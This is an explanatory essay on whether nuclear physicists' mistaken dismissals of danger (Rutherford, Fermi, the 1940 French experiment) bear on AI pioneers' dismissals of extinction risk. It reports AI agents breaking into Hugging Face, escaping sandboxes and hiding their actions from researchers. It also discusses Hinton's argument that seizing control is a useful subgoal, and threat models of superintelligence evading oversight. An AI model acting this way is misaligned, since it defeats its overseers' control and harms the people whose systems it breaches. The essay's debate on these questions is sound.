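# Nuclear scientists' dismissals of catastrophe as an analogy in the debate over AI risk

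## The nuclear comparison and the dispute over AI risk

The three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn that it could, while Yann LeCun dismisses the danger. Some writers on AI safety, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, answer dismissals like LeCun's with a comparison to nuclear physics. They argue that founders of that field publicly dismissed the power or the dangers of the atom and events proved them wrong, so a pioneer's dismissal of catastrophe is weak evidence that a technology is safe. Critics dispute both the history and the inference.

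In this debate, a pioneer is a scientist whose work founded a technology, and all three men qualify. Their award citation, reprinted in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, credits them with "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting vast numbers of internal settings. Nearly all of today's prominent AI systems use such networks. A dismissal is a public statement that a danger is impossible, negligible or too remote to matter.

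### What the three pioneers believe

Hinton, a Nobel laureate in Toronto, puts the odds that AI will kill everyone within the next few decades at 10% to 20%, according to *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026). His fear does not depend on a malicious user. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts an example in which someone gives an AI the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A much cleverer one would infer that the person wanted a better world for people to live in. Hinton still worries about the cleverer system because it would work out subgoals, or intermediate steps toward its goal, and taking control away from humans is a useful step toward almost any goal.

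Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. In September 2026 he told the news agency AFP that humanity is losing control of AI, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He sees autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks without supervision, as the central threat. In 2023 he and Hinton signed a one-sentence statement, drafted by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that called for treating extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

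LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and now runs his own company, AMI Labs. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

The dispute is about existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Most of the fear is about superintelligence, an AI system much more capable than humans at almost all mental tasks, and about the possibility that it might arise from an AI repeatedly improving its own code. Philbrick (2026) describes the worry that such a system could evade human oversight and then attack critical infrastructure or design chemical weapons.

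Better information has not so far led the three to agree. In July 2026 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton emphasizes that the agents worked together and hid what they were doing from the researchers. LeCun says that the agents followed their instructions, and that OpenAI had built leaky sandboxes, the sealed environments that should have held them. An outsider who cannot judge the engineering has to decide how much to trust each man, and the nuclear comparison is supposed to help with that decision.

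### Other comparisons between AI and the bomb

People compare AI with nuclear weapons for many reasons, and most of them have nothing to do with what the physicists dismissed. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) thinks that the nuclear analogy has become more prominent than all the others, which include electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials. She lists several versions. One is about the size of the danger, with advanced AI threatening humanity's survival as nuclear arsenals do. Another is about speed. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a program to race for advanced AI, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb. A few months later, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

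Other comparisons concern rules. Bengio wants guardrails for AI similar to nuclear arms controls. Others ask whether AI needs its own version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, or of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The nuclear-policy scholar Ankit Panda discussed the uses and limits of such ideas on the podcast Angry Planet. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj proposes the nuclear industry's self-regulation as a model for AI companies that fear one another's recklessness.

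These comparisons can fail without weakening the argument about dismissals. Gibbons cites two experts who object that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a powerful, general and improvable capability to the public. If they are right, a treaty designed for warheads may fit AI badly, but their objection has no bearing on whether Rutherford's mistake should make anyone doubt LeCun. Someone could also think AI far less destructive than a hydrogen bomb and still hold that pioneers are poor judges of what their inventions will do.

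Another version of the nuclear comparison is similar to the argument about dismissals and easily confused with it. In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Tallarita (2026) asks why scientists build things they believe could destroy civilisation, and looks for answers in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. One answer is fear of a rival. In 1940 two physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, told the British government that no structure could withstand an atomic bomb, that Germany might be developing one, and that the best reply was to have one as well. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, realised in the spring of 1941 that the bomb was inevitable. He began taking sleeping pills and said 28 years later that he had not missed a night since. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws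 a lesson about the moral responsibility of scientists from the same history.

Frisch, Peierls and Chadwick saw the danger and went ahead without dismissing it. Their example may explain why the staff of AI companies keep working on systems they fear, but it cannot show that experts who reassure the public are unreliable, because the three physicists were not reassuring anyone.

Tallarita's essay also contains a case that fits neither pattern neatly. In 1904 Frederick Soddy, an English chemist and pioneer of radioactivity, told an audience that whoever learned to release the energy inside heavy atoms would hold a weapon that could destroy the earth, but he then treated the prospect as unlikely. Soddy was therefore both the earliest of the prophets and an early dismisser, and a writer can quote the lecture selectively to present him as either. This is a first hint of selection bias, the error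 of drawing a general conclusion from cases picked because they fit it.

### The physics and the dates

The energy of a nuclear weapon comes from the nucleus, the small, dense core of an atom. When a neutron, a particle without electric charge, strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split in two, a process called fission. Each split releases millions of times more energy than burning a carbon atom in coal, along with two or three new neutrons. If these neutrons split more nuclei, which then release neutrons of their own, the result is a chain reaction. Whether the reaction continues or grows depends on the average number of new splits that each split causes. If that number is below one, the reaction dies out, and if it is exactly one, the reaction runs steadily, as in a power reactor. At two, the reaction doubles with every step, and in a bomb about eighty doublings take less than a millionth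 of a second.

Fusion is the opposite process, in which light nuclei merge. It also releases energy, but nuclei repel one another, so they collide hard enough to merge in large numbers only at temperatures of many millions of degrees. The sun's core is hot enough, and the centre of an exploding fission bomb is too, for an instant. This led to the fear of atmospheric ignition, in which a bomb's heat would start fusion in the air and the fusion would release enough heat to spread.

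Fallout is a slower danger. An explosion throws the radioactive fragments of split nuclei into the air, and the wind carries them, sometimes very far, before they settle on the ground. Frisch and Peierls understood this in 1940, when they warned that Britain probably could not use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians.

The events to which the debate keeps returning span 25 years:

- **1933:** Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the nucleus, calls the idea of drawing power from atoms "moonshine". In the same month the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard conceives of the chain reaction.
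- **1939:** News of fission reaches physicists around the world. Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist newly arrived in New York, thinks a chain reaction only a remote possibility.
- **1942:** Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist, raises the possibility of atmospheric ignition with colleagues who are planning the bomb. In December Fermi's team in Chicago runs the first controlled chain reaction.
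- **1945:** The United States tests an atomic bomb in New Mexico in July and destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.
- **1946:** Teller and two colleagues set down in a report the calculation that the air would not ignite.
- **1958:** Teller, by now the best-known champion of the hydrogen bomb, which adds fusion to fission, argues in public that fallout from weapons tests poses very little danger.

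Rutherford made his remark about nine years before Fermi's reactor and less than twelve years before Hiroshima. He died in 1937, before anyone had discovered fission.

### Two kinds of dismissal

Rutherford in 1933 and Teller in 1946 were addressing different questions. Rutherford's remark was a denial of feasibility, the claim that nobody can build a dangerous technology, or not for a very long time. The 1946 report on atmospheric ignition was an assurance of safety, the claim that a technology will not cause the feared harm once it is built or tested. Teller's statements on fallout were also assurances of safety.

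A scientist can be bad at predicting which technologies are feasible and good at judging whether a particular device will cause a catastrophe, because the two tasks draw on different knowledge. Denying that something is feasible requires a forecast about every discovery that might be made in the years ahead, and one surprise can prove it wrong. In 1933, no physicist knew that a uranium nucleus could split. The claim that a particular bomb will not ignite the air concerns a known design and reactions that laboratories can measure, and colleagues can check the calculation line by line. Rutherford's failed forecast is therefore little evidence of how well Teller and his colleagues could calculate the heating and cooling of air. Nor would a correct calculation about the air show that physicists could predict what engineers would build in ten years' time.

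A mistaken denial of feasibility deprives the public of time it might have used to prepare, whereas a mistaken assurance of safety means that the harm itself occurs. If that harm is extinction, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

LeCun offered both kinds of dismissal in a single appearance. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that LeCun, speaking in Seoul in October 2026, called an AI takeover science fiction and said that present systems are not smart enough to control humanity. He added that because AI advances gradually, a machine with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear and rule over people. These claims deny feasibility, or come close to it. He also gave an assurance of safety, saying that AI development, under proper safety standards, is safer than building jet aircraft.

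LeCun's assurance resembles a forecast to the extent that it covers a machine nobody has yet designed. He expects future AI to need an entirely new kind of system, one that understands the physical world and predicts the results of its own actions. The 1946 report, by contrast, dealt with a known device, since several bombs had exploded by then. The record of scientific forecasts is therefore more relevant to his assurance than the distinction alone would suggest.

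### How much a pioneer's word is worth

Statisticians use the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Here the evidence is a famous pioneer's statement that AI is safe, and the hypotheses are that AI is safe and that it will destroy humanity. If pioneers would nearly always reassure the public when AI is safe and hardly ever when it is dangerous, a reassurance is strong evidence of safety. If they would reassure the public about equally often in either case, out of pride, commercial interest or failure to look into the matter, a reassurance is almost no evidence either way.

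In its most careful form, the nuclear analogy is an argument that this ratio is close to one. A statement that carries no information leaves the listener as worried as before, so someone who becomes more afraid of AI after hearing that Rutherford was wrong has made a further inference that the story does not support.

The same test applies to warnings. LeCun runs an AI company and has a commercial reason to call the technology safe. Bengio has an institutional reason to call other AI dangerous, because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build trustworthy AI and has received C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. These interests give an outsider some reason to think that each man might say the same thing whatever the truth was, but they don't show that either is mistaken.

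There are three positions on these points. The first is that a pioneer's dismissal deserves little weight, because founders of a field have dismissed real dangers before and have motives to do so again. The second is that the people who build a technology understand it best, that writers on AI safety have cherry-picked or misread the nuclear cases, and that the physicists' most careful reassurance, the one about the atmosphere, was correct. The third is that pioneers' warnings deserve doubt too. The science writer Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, regards extinction by AI as a story that the AI industry itself has imposed on the public. Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, said that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. The first and third positions are compatible, but someone who holds both cannot cite Hinton's eminence as a reason for alarm.

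These camps disagree partly about what Rutherford, Fermi and Teller actually claimed and whether it was false. They also disagree about statistics, since even an accurate list of failed predictions proves little without the same person's or group's correct ones. Two further disputes are whether skill at building AI helps someone foresee its effects, and whether today's reassurances rest on anything that outsiders can check, as they could check a calculation of whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

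The last disagreement is over which side bears the burden of proof and how much certainty is required. Huang, who wants evidence before he will take the danger seriously, complained that Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate is not grounded in science. Hinton, who wants evidence before anyone takes the risk, replied that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction, and that nobody would get on a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing.

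## The case for giving little weight to a pioneer's dismissal

In 2017 many heads of AI laboratories were saying that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, was too far off for useful work on its safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied with examples from the history of technology. Yudkowsky (2017) wrote in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that for the public, and often for the leading scientists too, "key technological developments still seem decades away, five years before they show up". Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Yudkowsky also cites Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and Fermi's doubts about the chain reaction.

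Yudkowsky attributes such errors to the limited evidence researchers have. Someone who calls a technology fifty years away usually means that he cannot see how to build it, and he would feel the same if the breakthrough were two years away. When the breakthrough comes depends on what the best-informed team knows, but everyone else judges by their own knowledge. Researchers also judge difficulty by the tools they have. A physicist in 1933 split atoms laboriously, by firing particles at them, and perhaps felt that people who talked of atomic power stations thought his job was easy. AI engineers in 2017 stayed up late getting unstable programs to work, yet Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could by then do in a week everything the whole field had done with neural networks five years earlier.

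He also doubted that the experts had thought their forecasts through. At one conference he asked a panel of famous AI researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them and a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, the best score on the schemas had risen from between 50% and 60% to about 70%.

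Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 researchers as evidence. One group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Another group was asked about every task instead of every occupation, and gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody had a real estimate. A reader commented on the essay that the first group had just answered questions about increasingly difficult occupations, which may have led it to give a later date for the final question.

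In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell tells the story of Rutherford and Szilard and concludes that nobody should stake humanity's future on human ingenuity falling short. He also writes that when technical audiences first hear about AI risk, some people deny the problem, some change the subject to other problems, and some propose an instant solution. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) quotes this passage in *AI Risk Skepticism*.

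The science writer Tom Chivers makes a gentler case in an essay for UnHerd (2025). He asks the reader to imagine being an educated person in the early 1930s, when Soddy believes that splitting atoms could release enormous energy and Rutherford does not. A layperson cannot check either man's physics, and can find an eminent expert to support whichever view they already hold. Chivers thinks the right response was uncertainty, and that anyone uncertain whether a technology could destroy the world should be a bit scared, though he expects humanity to survive. He compares Hinton and Bengio to Soddy, and LeCun, who calls the idea of extinction "preposterously ridiculous", to Rutherford.

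Chivers argues from the experts' disagreement, so his argument does not depend on Rutherford having been wrong. Uncertainty would have been the right response in 1933 even if nobody had ever discovered fission. Most historical objections therefore do not affect his argument. But he gives no way to tell how uncertain to be, and the same reasoning would apply to any dispute in which one eminent scientist predicts disaster.

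The reasoning that these writers share has five steps:

1. Founders of a technology have declared it impossible or remote shortly before it arrived.
2. They erred because they judged the future by their own knowledge and tools, and the pioneers of AI judge in the same way.
3. A pioneer who judges in that way will dismiss a danger in much the same words whether or not the danger is real.
4. A pioneer's dismissal therefore does little to lower the probability of catastrophe.
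5. When the catastrophe is human extinction, a probability that has fallen only a little still calls for precautions.

The researcher Michael Aird disputes the historical premise, arguing that a few famous failures may not be typical. The second step also has a gap, because Wright, Rutherford and Fermi all denied that something was feasible. Discounting assurances that something is safe requires a further argument.

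### How much a dismissal should change anyone's mind

The modest conclusion is that nobody should bet lives on a dismissal. The philosopher Toby Ord takes this view in *The Precipice* (2020). He grants that an eminent scientist's confident denial is a reason to doubt that a technology is coming, but he thinks the scientists' record is too poor to risk lives on. Russell and Chivers take about the same position. The strong conclusion is that a dismissal carries no information, so its likelihood ratio is exactly one.

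Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe from AI at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then hears a pioneer dismiss it. On the strong view, the chance stays at 10%. But if pioneers are three times as likely to dismiss the danger when AI is safe as when it is not, the odds fall to 1 to 27, and the chance to about 3.6%. That is a large change, so the dismissal is useful evidence. The modest conclusion requires only that the remaining risk still be serious, and few people would board an aeroplane with a 3.6% chance of crashing.

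On questions of timing, Yudkowsky comes close to the strong view. He points out that people said flight was decades away when it was, as well as when it wasn't. He suspects that most claims about AGI being far off, or near, aren't based on any model of progress. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a more recent statement of the argument and focuses on first intuitions. It questions where Fermi could have got his estimate of about a 10% chance of a chain reaction.

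Another reader of the 2017 essay objected that the absence of visible progress is still evidence, though weak, that nothing is imminent. Yudkowsky's own account of Fermi supports this objection. He notes that three months before the reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought a sustained chain reaction was impossible or decades away, because he knew everything the project knew. This well-informed pioneer's opinion changed as the danger came closer, so it carried some information. The strong view is therefore false as a general rule, although it may hold for a pioneer who is not following the leading project.

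### The French experiment and *Scientific American*

Fermi's 10% was a guess. A dismissal based on a measurement ought to carry more weight, and *Scientific American* printed one in May 1940. In *Don't Worry—It Can't Happen*, staff writer Jean Harrington (1940) described the alarm that followed the discovery of fission. People feared that uranium samples being bombarded at Columbia University might blow up New York, and it seemed ominous that news of German fission research had stopped for some months. Harrington reassured them with an experiment from Paris, where physicists had set off a chain reaction in uranium and it had died out by itself.

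Frédéric Joliot, who had shared a Nobel Prize with his wife, Irène Curie, led the Paris team. In April 1939 he, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported that each fission released 3.5 neutrons on average, according to *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986). The true figure is lower, but still high enough for a chain reaction if few enough neutrons are lost.

In a doctoral thesis, Delime (2022) reconstructs what the team did next. A Belgian mining company delivered about five tonnes of uranium oxide, a dense black powder. The physicists mixed the powder with water, packed it into a copper sphere and sank it in a much larger vessel of water. They irradiated the oxide with neutrons and measured how many more neutrons appeared, using strips of dysprosium, a metal that becomes radioactive when neutrons strike it. That summer they began with a sphere 30 centimetres across, and in August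 they reached 50 centimetres.

The extra neutrons came from a real chain reaction, but each generation was smaller than the one before. If every 100 neutrons lead to 80 in the next generation, those 80 lead to 64, and the process ends after a total of about 500 neutrons. In general, if a reaction starts with N neutrons and each generation is k times the size of the last, the total is N/(1 − k), as long as k is below one. If k is 1.05, the total grows without limit, and 100 neutrons become more than 13,000 after a hundred generations.

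Water kept k below one. Neutrons leave a split nucleus at high speed, but slow ones are much better at splitting uranium-235, the form, or isotope, that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Physicists therefore surround the uranium with a moderator, a material whose light nuclei slow the neutrons as they bounce off. The hydrogen in water slows neutrons very well, but it also absorbs them. The uranium absorbed more of them as they slowed, leaving too few to sustain a chain reaction.

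A different moderator changed the result. In heavy water, each hydrogen nucleus already has an extra neutron and seldom absorbs another, and pure graphite also absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi's 1942 reactor used graphite and natural uranium. Joliot and Kowarski started France's first reactor in December 1948 with heavy water and uranium oxide. *French atomic reactor* (Europhysics News, 2009) recounts that the builders could use uranium the French had hidden in a Moroccan mine during the war.

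A bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235 needs no moderator, because fast neutrons cause enough fissions to produce an explosion. The same is true of plutonium, which reactors make from the common isotope, uranium-238. Physicists had assumed a bomb would need tons of uranium, but in the spring when the reassuring article appeared, Frisch and Peierls calculated that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough.

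### What the experimenters believed

Harrington was a journalist, so the magazine article is poor evidence of how pioneers go wrong. The article also included the French team's caution that their result might hold only for their set-up, a large mass of uranium under water.

The team had not dismissed anything. It called its 1939 paper in the Journal de Physique et le Radium "Evidence for a chain nuclear reaction", but Harrington told readers that the reaction had failed. In May 1939 the team took out three patents, one of them for an explosive. Delime quotes a memorandum of late August 1939 in which Halban calls the results very encouraging and writes of high hopes for the chain reaction. The team was already considering heavy water and graphite. In March 1940, two months before Harrington's article, a French mission secretly brought 167 litres of heavy water out of Norway, which the Royal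 Society's *Nuclear secrets* (2018) describes as the only stockpile in existence.

The magazine's readers were also aware of the danger. Badash and colleagues find that any literate person in 1939 could have known that atomic bombs were conceivable. That July, *Scientific American* published an editorial about what might happen if the human race would not leave its new playthings alone.

Despite these objections, one sentence of the article is still an example of error. After reporting the French caution, Harrington added that most scientists thought the result "very likely true in general", and many of them did think something like it. In August 1939 the physicist Mark Oliphant, who had been running similar tests in Birmingham, wrote of "very great doubt" that uranium could ever sustain a chain reaction without isotope separation. Fermi's reactor later sustained one with unseparated uranium.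 Henry Tizard, the British government's chief scientific adviser, felt that nobody could make a bomb.

The article was right that the laboratories were safe, since no sample at Columbia blew up New York. The mistake was to extend the result from one arrangement of uranium and water to uranium in general. The pioneers who had done the experiment did not make it, which counts against using the article as evidence that pioneers are blind to danger.

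### When a negative result applies to new conditions

In *Don't Worry*, an essay that borrows Harrington's title, the existential risk researcher Anders Sandberg asks what would justify going from one failed experiment to a general assurance. He gives three conditions: nobody can change the circumstances of the experiment, the result extrapolates smoothly beyond them, or the impossibility is relevant to the risk.

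Sandberg joins the conditions with "or", but relevance seems necessary in every case. A negative result can be general if the circumstances are fixed or if it extrapolates smoothly, but it must also rule out the harm. The claim that no machine can produce energy from nothing passes easily, because no engineer can change the law of conservation of energy. The claim about uranium failed because engineers could change the moderator and the isotope. It also did not extrapolate smoothly, because a small improvement can take k past one.

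Sandberg applies his test to the claim that AI will never stop hallucinating (confidently stating falsehoods). Some people find this comforting because they think any long, harmful plan an AI attempted would fail as its mistakes piled up.

Engineers can change the circumstances here too, for instance by having one program check another's work. Extrapolation is also unreliable, because a small improvement in accuracy can make a large difference over many steps. If a plan has a hundred steps and every step must succeed, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the plan in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9%, it completes the plan in about 90%. Sandberg observes that people also hallucinate and can still be dangerous. Even if the claim about hallucination remains true forever, it would not show that AI is safe.

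This does not show that AI is dangerous either. A sceptic could meet Sandberg's conditions by showing that the errors persist under every method of training and checking, and that no seriously harmful plan could succeed despite them. Such an argument would deserve much more weight than simply pointing out that today's systems make mistakes.

### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Sandberg relates the mistake to two faults that the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described in *Profiles of the Future*. Forecasters show a failure of nerve when they have the facts but will not follow them to their conclusion, and a failure of imagination when they assume that nothing important lies outside what they already know.

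The physicists of the 1930s provide examples of both. The failure of imagination came before 1939, when, as Badash and colleagues explain, everyone who hoped for atomic energy was hoping to make known processes more efficient, and nobody anticipated a new phenomenon such as fission. In April 1939 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr understood that pure uranium-235 might explode, but thought it preposterous to expect anyone to separate enough of it. He said a bomb would take "the entire efforts of a country". The United States then spent two billion dollars and built one. Bohr's mistake was closer to a failure of nerve, because he had the physics right but doubted the engineering.

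A failure of nerve is easier to correct than a failure of imagination, because the facts are already available and someone can do the calculation, as Frisch and Peierls did. Calculation can't correct a failure of imagination, because the relevant phenomenon hasn't been discovered. Clarke concluded that a distinguished elderly scientist who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Taken literally, this claim goes further than Yudkowsky's, because it would make a dismissal evidence that the thing is possible.

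However, Clarke's terms apply only to people who predicted too little. In 1900 the American chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light people's bicycles. People who doubted this were right, and they did not lack nerve or imagination. Failures of nerve and imagination are easy to identify afterwards, but a listener in 1900 or 1939 could not have used them to tell which doubts were correct.

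### Whether AI's builders are the right experts

These arguments all concern forecasts of what people will be able to build. Yampolskiy makes one that also applies to assurances of safety. He argues that most AI experts are not experts in AI safety. They specialise in areas such as computer vision or pattern recognition, which doesn't qualify them to judge the dangers, just as writing software doesn't make someone an expert in computer security. He compares them to a person who knows everything about cement but may have no idea where a building needs its emergency exits.

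He adds that AI researchers have a conflict of interest, because their careers, reputations and stock options depend on AI developing without obstruction. He compares them with the tobacco companies that assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. The comparison is unfair to some researchers, since the tobacco companies were selling a product with a known record of harm and superintelligence does not exist yet. The conflict of interest still supports the third step of the argument.

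The cement analogy is imperfect because specialists in emergency exits have learned from real fires, whereas nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence. Yampolskiy concedes that such systems do not exist and that no one can test their safety. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compares proposals for controlling AGI to designing airbags before anyone has thought of cars. They answer that AI already acts in the world, so researchers can study its safety now. That is a good reason to prefer a safety researcher's judgement of existing systems to that of someone who has only built them, but the preference is much harder to justify for superintelligence, which neither of them can examine.

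## The case for trusting the people who build the systems

LeCun thinks people who build machines understand their safety better than the critics do. While he still worked at Meta, he told TIME (*Yann LeCun*) that imagining hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up takes little skill, but designing one that doesn't takes real expertise. He called people who say AI is unsafe naive. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who taught at Berkeley and now works at the French research institute Inria, holds a similar view. In October 2026 he told the newspaper Libération that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" (Cerf 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*).

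If the two men are right that making a system work and making it safe are largely the same job, Yampolskiy's comparison of AI researchers to cement specialists fails. They support this view with several arguments, some much better than others.

### What present systems cannot do

In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old does without training, and that no car can drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. He concluded that understanding language is easy and understanding the real world is not (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). In an April lecture at Brown University, he said that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, 2026, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*).

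LeCun gives technical reasons in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google. A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns by predicting the next word. It can assign a probability to every candidate because the number of words is finite. Nobody can do the same for every possible next frame of a video, so a machine trained this way learns much less about how objects move.

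Language models also lack what LeCun calls a world model, which predicts how a possible action would change the current state of the world. A system with a world model can plan in a new situation by searching for a series of actions that leads to its goal. Without one, a system needs training for every kind of question and can suddenly look stupid when a question is unusual.

An AI that tried to take power from people would face a very unfamiliar situation and human resistance. If LeCun is right about the missing abilities, today's systems would fail. Outsiders can test this assurance of safety because it is about machines that exist. LeCun also denies feasibility. He told Axios in May 2026, for *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, that current tools will not lead to human-level AI "for quite a while".

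This argument is weak because it assumes that a dangerous AI would need those abilities. 박 reports that LeCun said in Seoul that AI merely reproduces what people already know, but made an exception for mathematics and software development. A program can break into computers without knowing how to drive, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Writing software is also one of the main skills needed to build better AI.

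The assurance will also no longer hold if LeCun succeeds in his own work. His company is trying to build world models, and he told Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. LeCun is a poor match for Rutherford because he expects the technology to arrive and denies only that the present method leads to it.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replies to arguments of this kind in *Munk AI debate*, an essay about a 2023 public debate in which LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell faced Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Byrnes understands LeCun to believe human-level AI might be only 5 to 20 years away, but he thinks the date matters less than the debaters supposed. If astronomers found a giant meteor that would hit the earth in 2123, he writes, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat.

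LeCun also asked in Seoul how anyone could make sure that a system will act safely if it cannot predict the consequences of its actions. By that standard, nobody can vouch for the safety of today's agents. LeCun can reply that they are too weak to do catastrophic harm, but if their weakness is what keeps people safe, every improvement makes people a little less safe.

### Gradual progress and the chance to fix faults

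LeCun's claim that AI advances too gradually for a superhuman machine to appear suddenly is also a denial of feasibility, but a narrow one, because he accepts that such a machine will eventually exist. He told Manyika that the field still needs a few conceptual breakthroughs, and that a team of ten people working in secret could not possibly supply them. New ideas can take decades to mature, as deep learning did. If progress comes in small steps that many laboratories can see, people should find each fault first in a fairly weak system and fix it before anyone builds a stronger one.

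In September 2026, 22 AI researchers released a paper through a programme at the University of Cambridge on what would happen if automating AI research set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. They warned that the extreme outcome could be human extinction, according to 김 (2026), in *“AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망” vs “AI는 폭주 안한다”*. The same article quotes Huang's answer that AI does not run out of control.

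The arithmetic of chain reactions helps show what they disagree about. Suppose each advance in AI leads to further advances with a combined size k times its own. If k is below one, the series dies out, as the neutrons did in Paris. If k is above one, the series keeps growing until something else stops it, such as a shortage of computer chips. A slow rise in k, as AI took over more of the research, could therefore end in a sudden change.

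Nobody knows what k is for AI. LeCun has a good reason to think it is low, because a system that mostly reproduces human knowledge will not produce the conceptual breakthroughs he considers necessary. But his exception for mathematics weakens this reason, since new mathematics consists of new ideas.

Even if research remains slow, people may adopt its results quickly. LeCun himself recalls that almost every mobile speech recogniser used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing that deep learning improved speech recognition. A fault that takes two years to discover could by then be in almost every phone. In speech recognition, such a fault would be a nuisance that engineers could correct with an update.

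### Safety as ordinary engineering

LeCun develops the jet-engine comparison in the TIME interview. He says Yudkowsky believes that if engineers get a superintelligent system slightly wrong and switch it on, it will immediately escape their control. LeCun compares this to imagining that engineers in 1960 would build the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it, and hope it didn't blow up. Engineers actually spent decades testing jets and making small corrections, and airliners became extremely safe. He expects AI to follow the same course.

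Jordan blames the July break-in on a lack of such discipline. He told Cerf that chemical engineers would never have let explosions happen just to see how badly things could go wrong. He thinks OpenAI did something like that by running "rather stupid experiments" in which it let its agents act freely.

The comparison is an assurance of safety, but in Seoul LeCun made that assurance conditional on proper safety standards. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a talk in which he similarly considered major harm extremely unlikely when engineers build the systems properly. Yet neither he nor Jordan thinks the leading companies are building them properly. LeCun told Forlini that many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Someone who trusts both men completely should therefore feel less reassured about the AI that OpenAI is building than about well-engineered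 AI.

Byrnes compares this kind of reassurance to fire safety. The chief of the fire department thinks constantly about fires spreading through the city. Because he does, they seldom spread, and an outside observer can say that they are not a big problem. LeCun argued in the debate that there is no existential risk because people will solve the problem, whereas Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the risk so that they would solve it. On this point the two sides differ less about the danger than about whether people will do the necessary work without being warned.

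LeCun proposes that engineers give an AI fixed objectives, some describing its task and others acting as guardrails. The system would search for an action that completes the task, and its design would prevent it from choosing one that breaks a guardrail. He thinks writing the guardrails is manageable because it resembles writing laws for people.

The guarantee covers only the results that the system's world model predicts, because those are what it compares when planning. A delivery robot with a rule against hitting people could wrongly predict that a doorway will be empty, obey the rule in its plan, and still knock someone over. The comparison with laws also assumes that someone can correct mistakes. Legislators close a loophole after people have used it, and the police can stop a person who breaks the law, but a superintelligent system might be able to prevent both.

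Aircraft designers could also correct their mistakes. TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that the trial and error behind today's safe airliners killed thousands of passengers. The method still worked because each crash destroyed one aircraft and investigators were alive to study the wreckage. If an AI failure killed everyone or put a hostile system permanently in charge, no one could correct the mistake.

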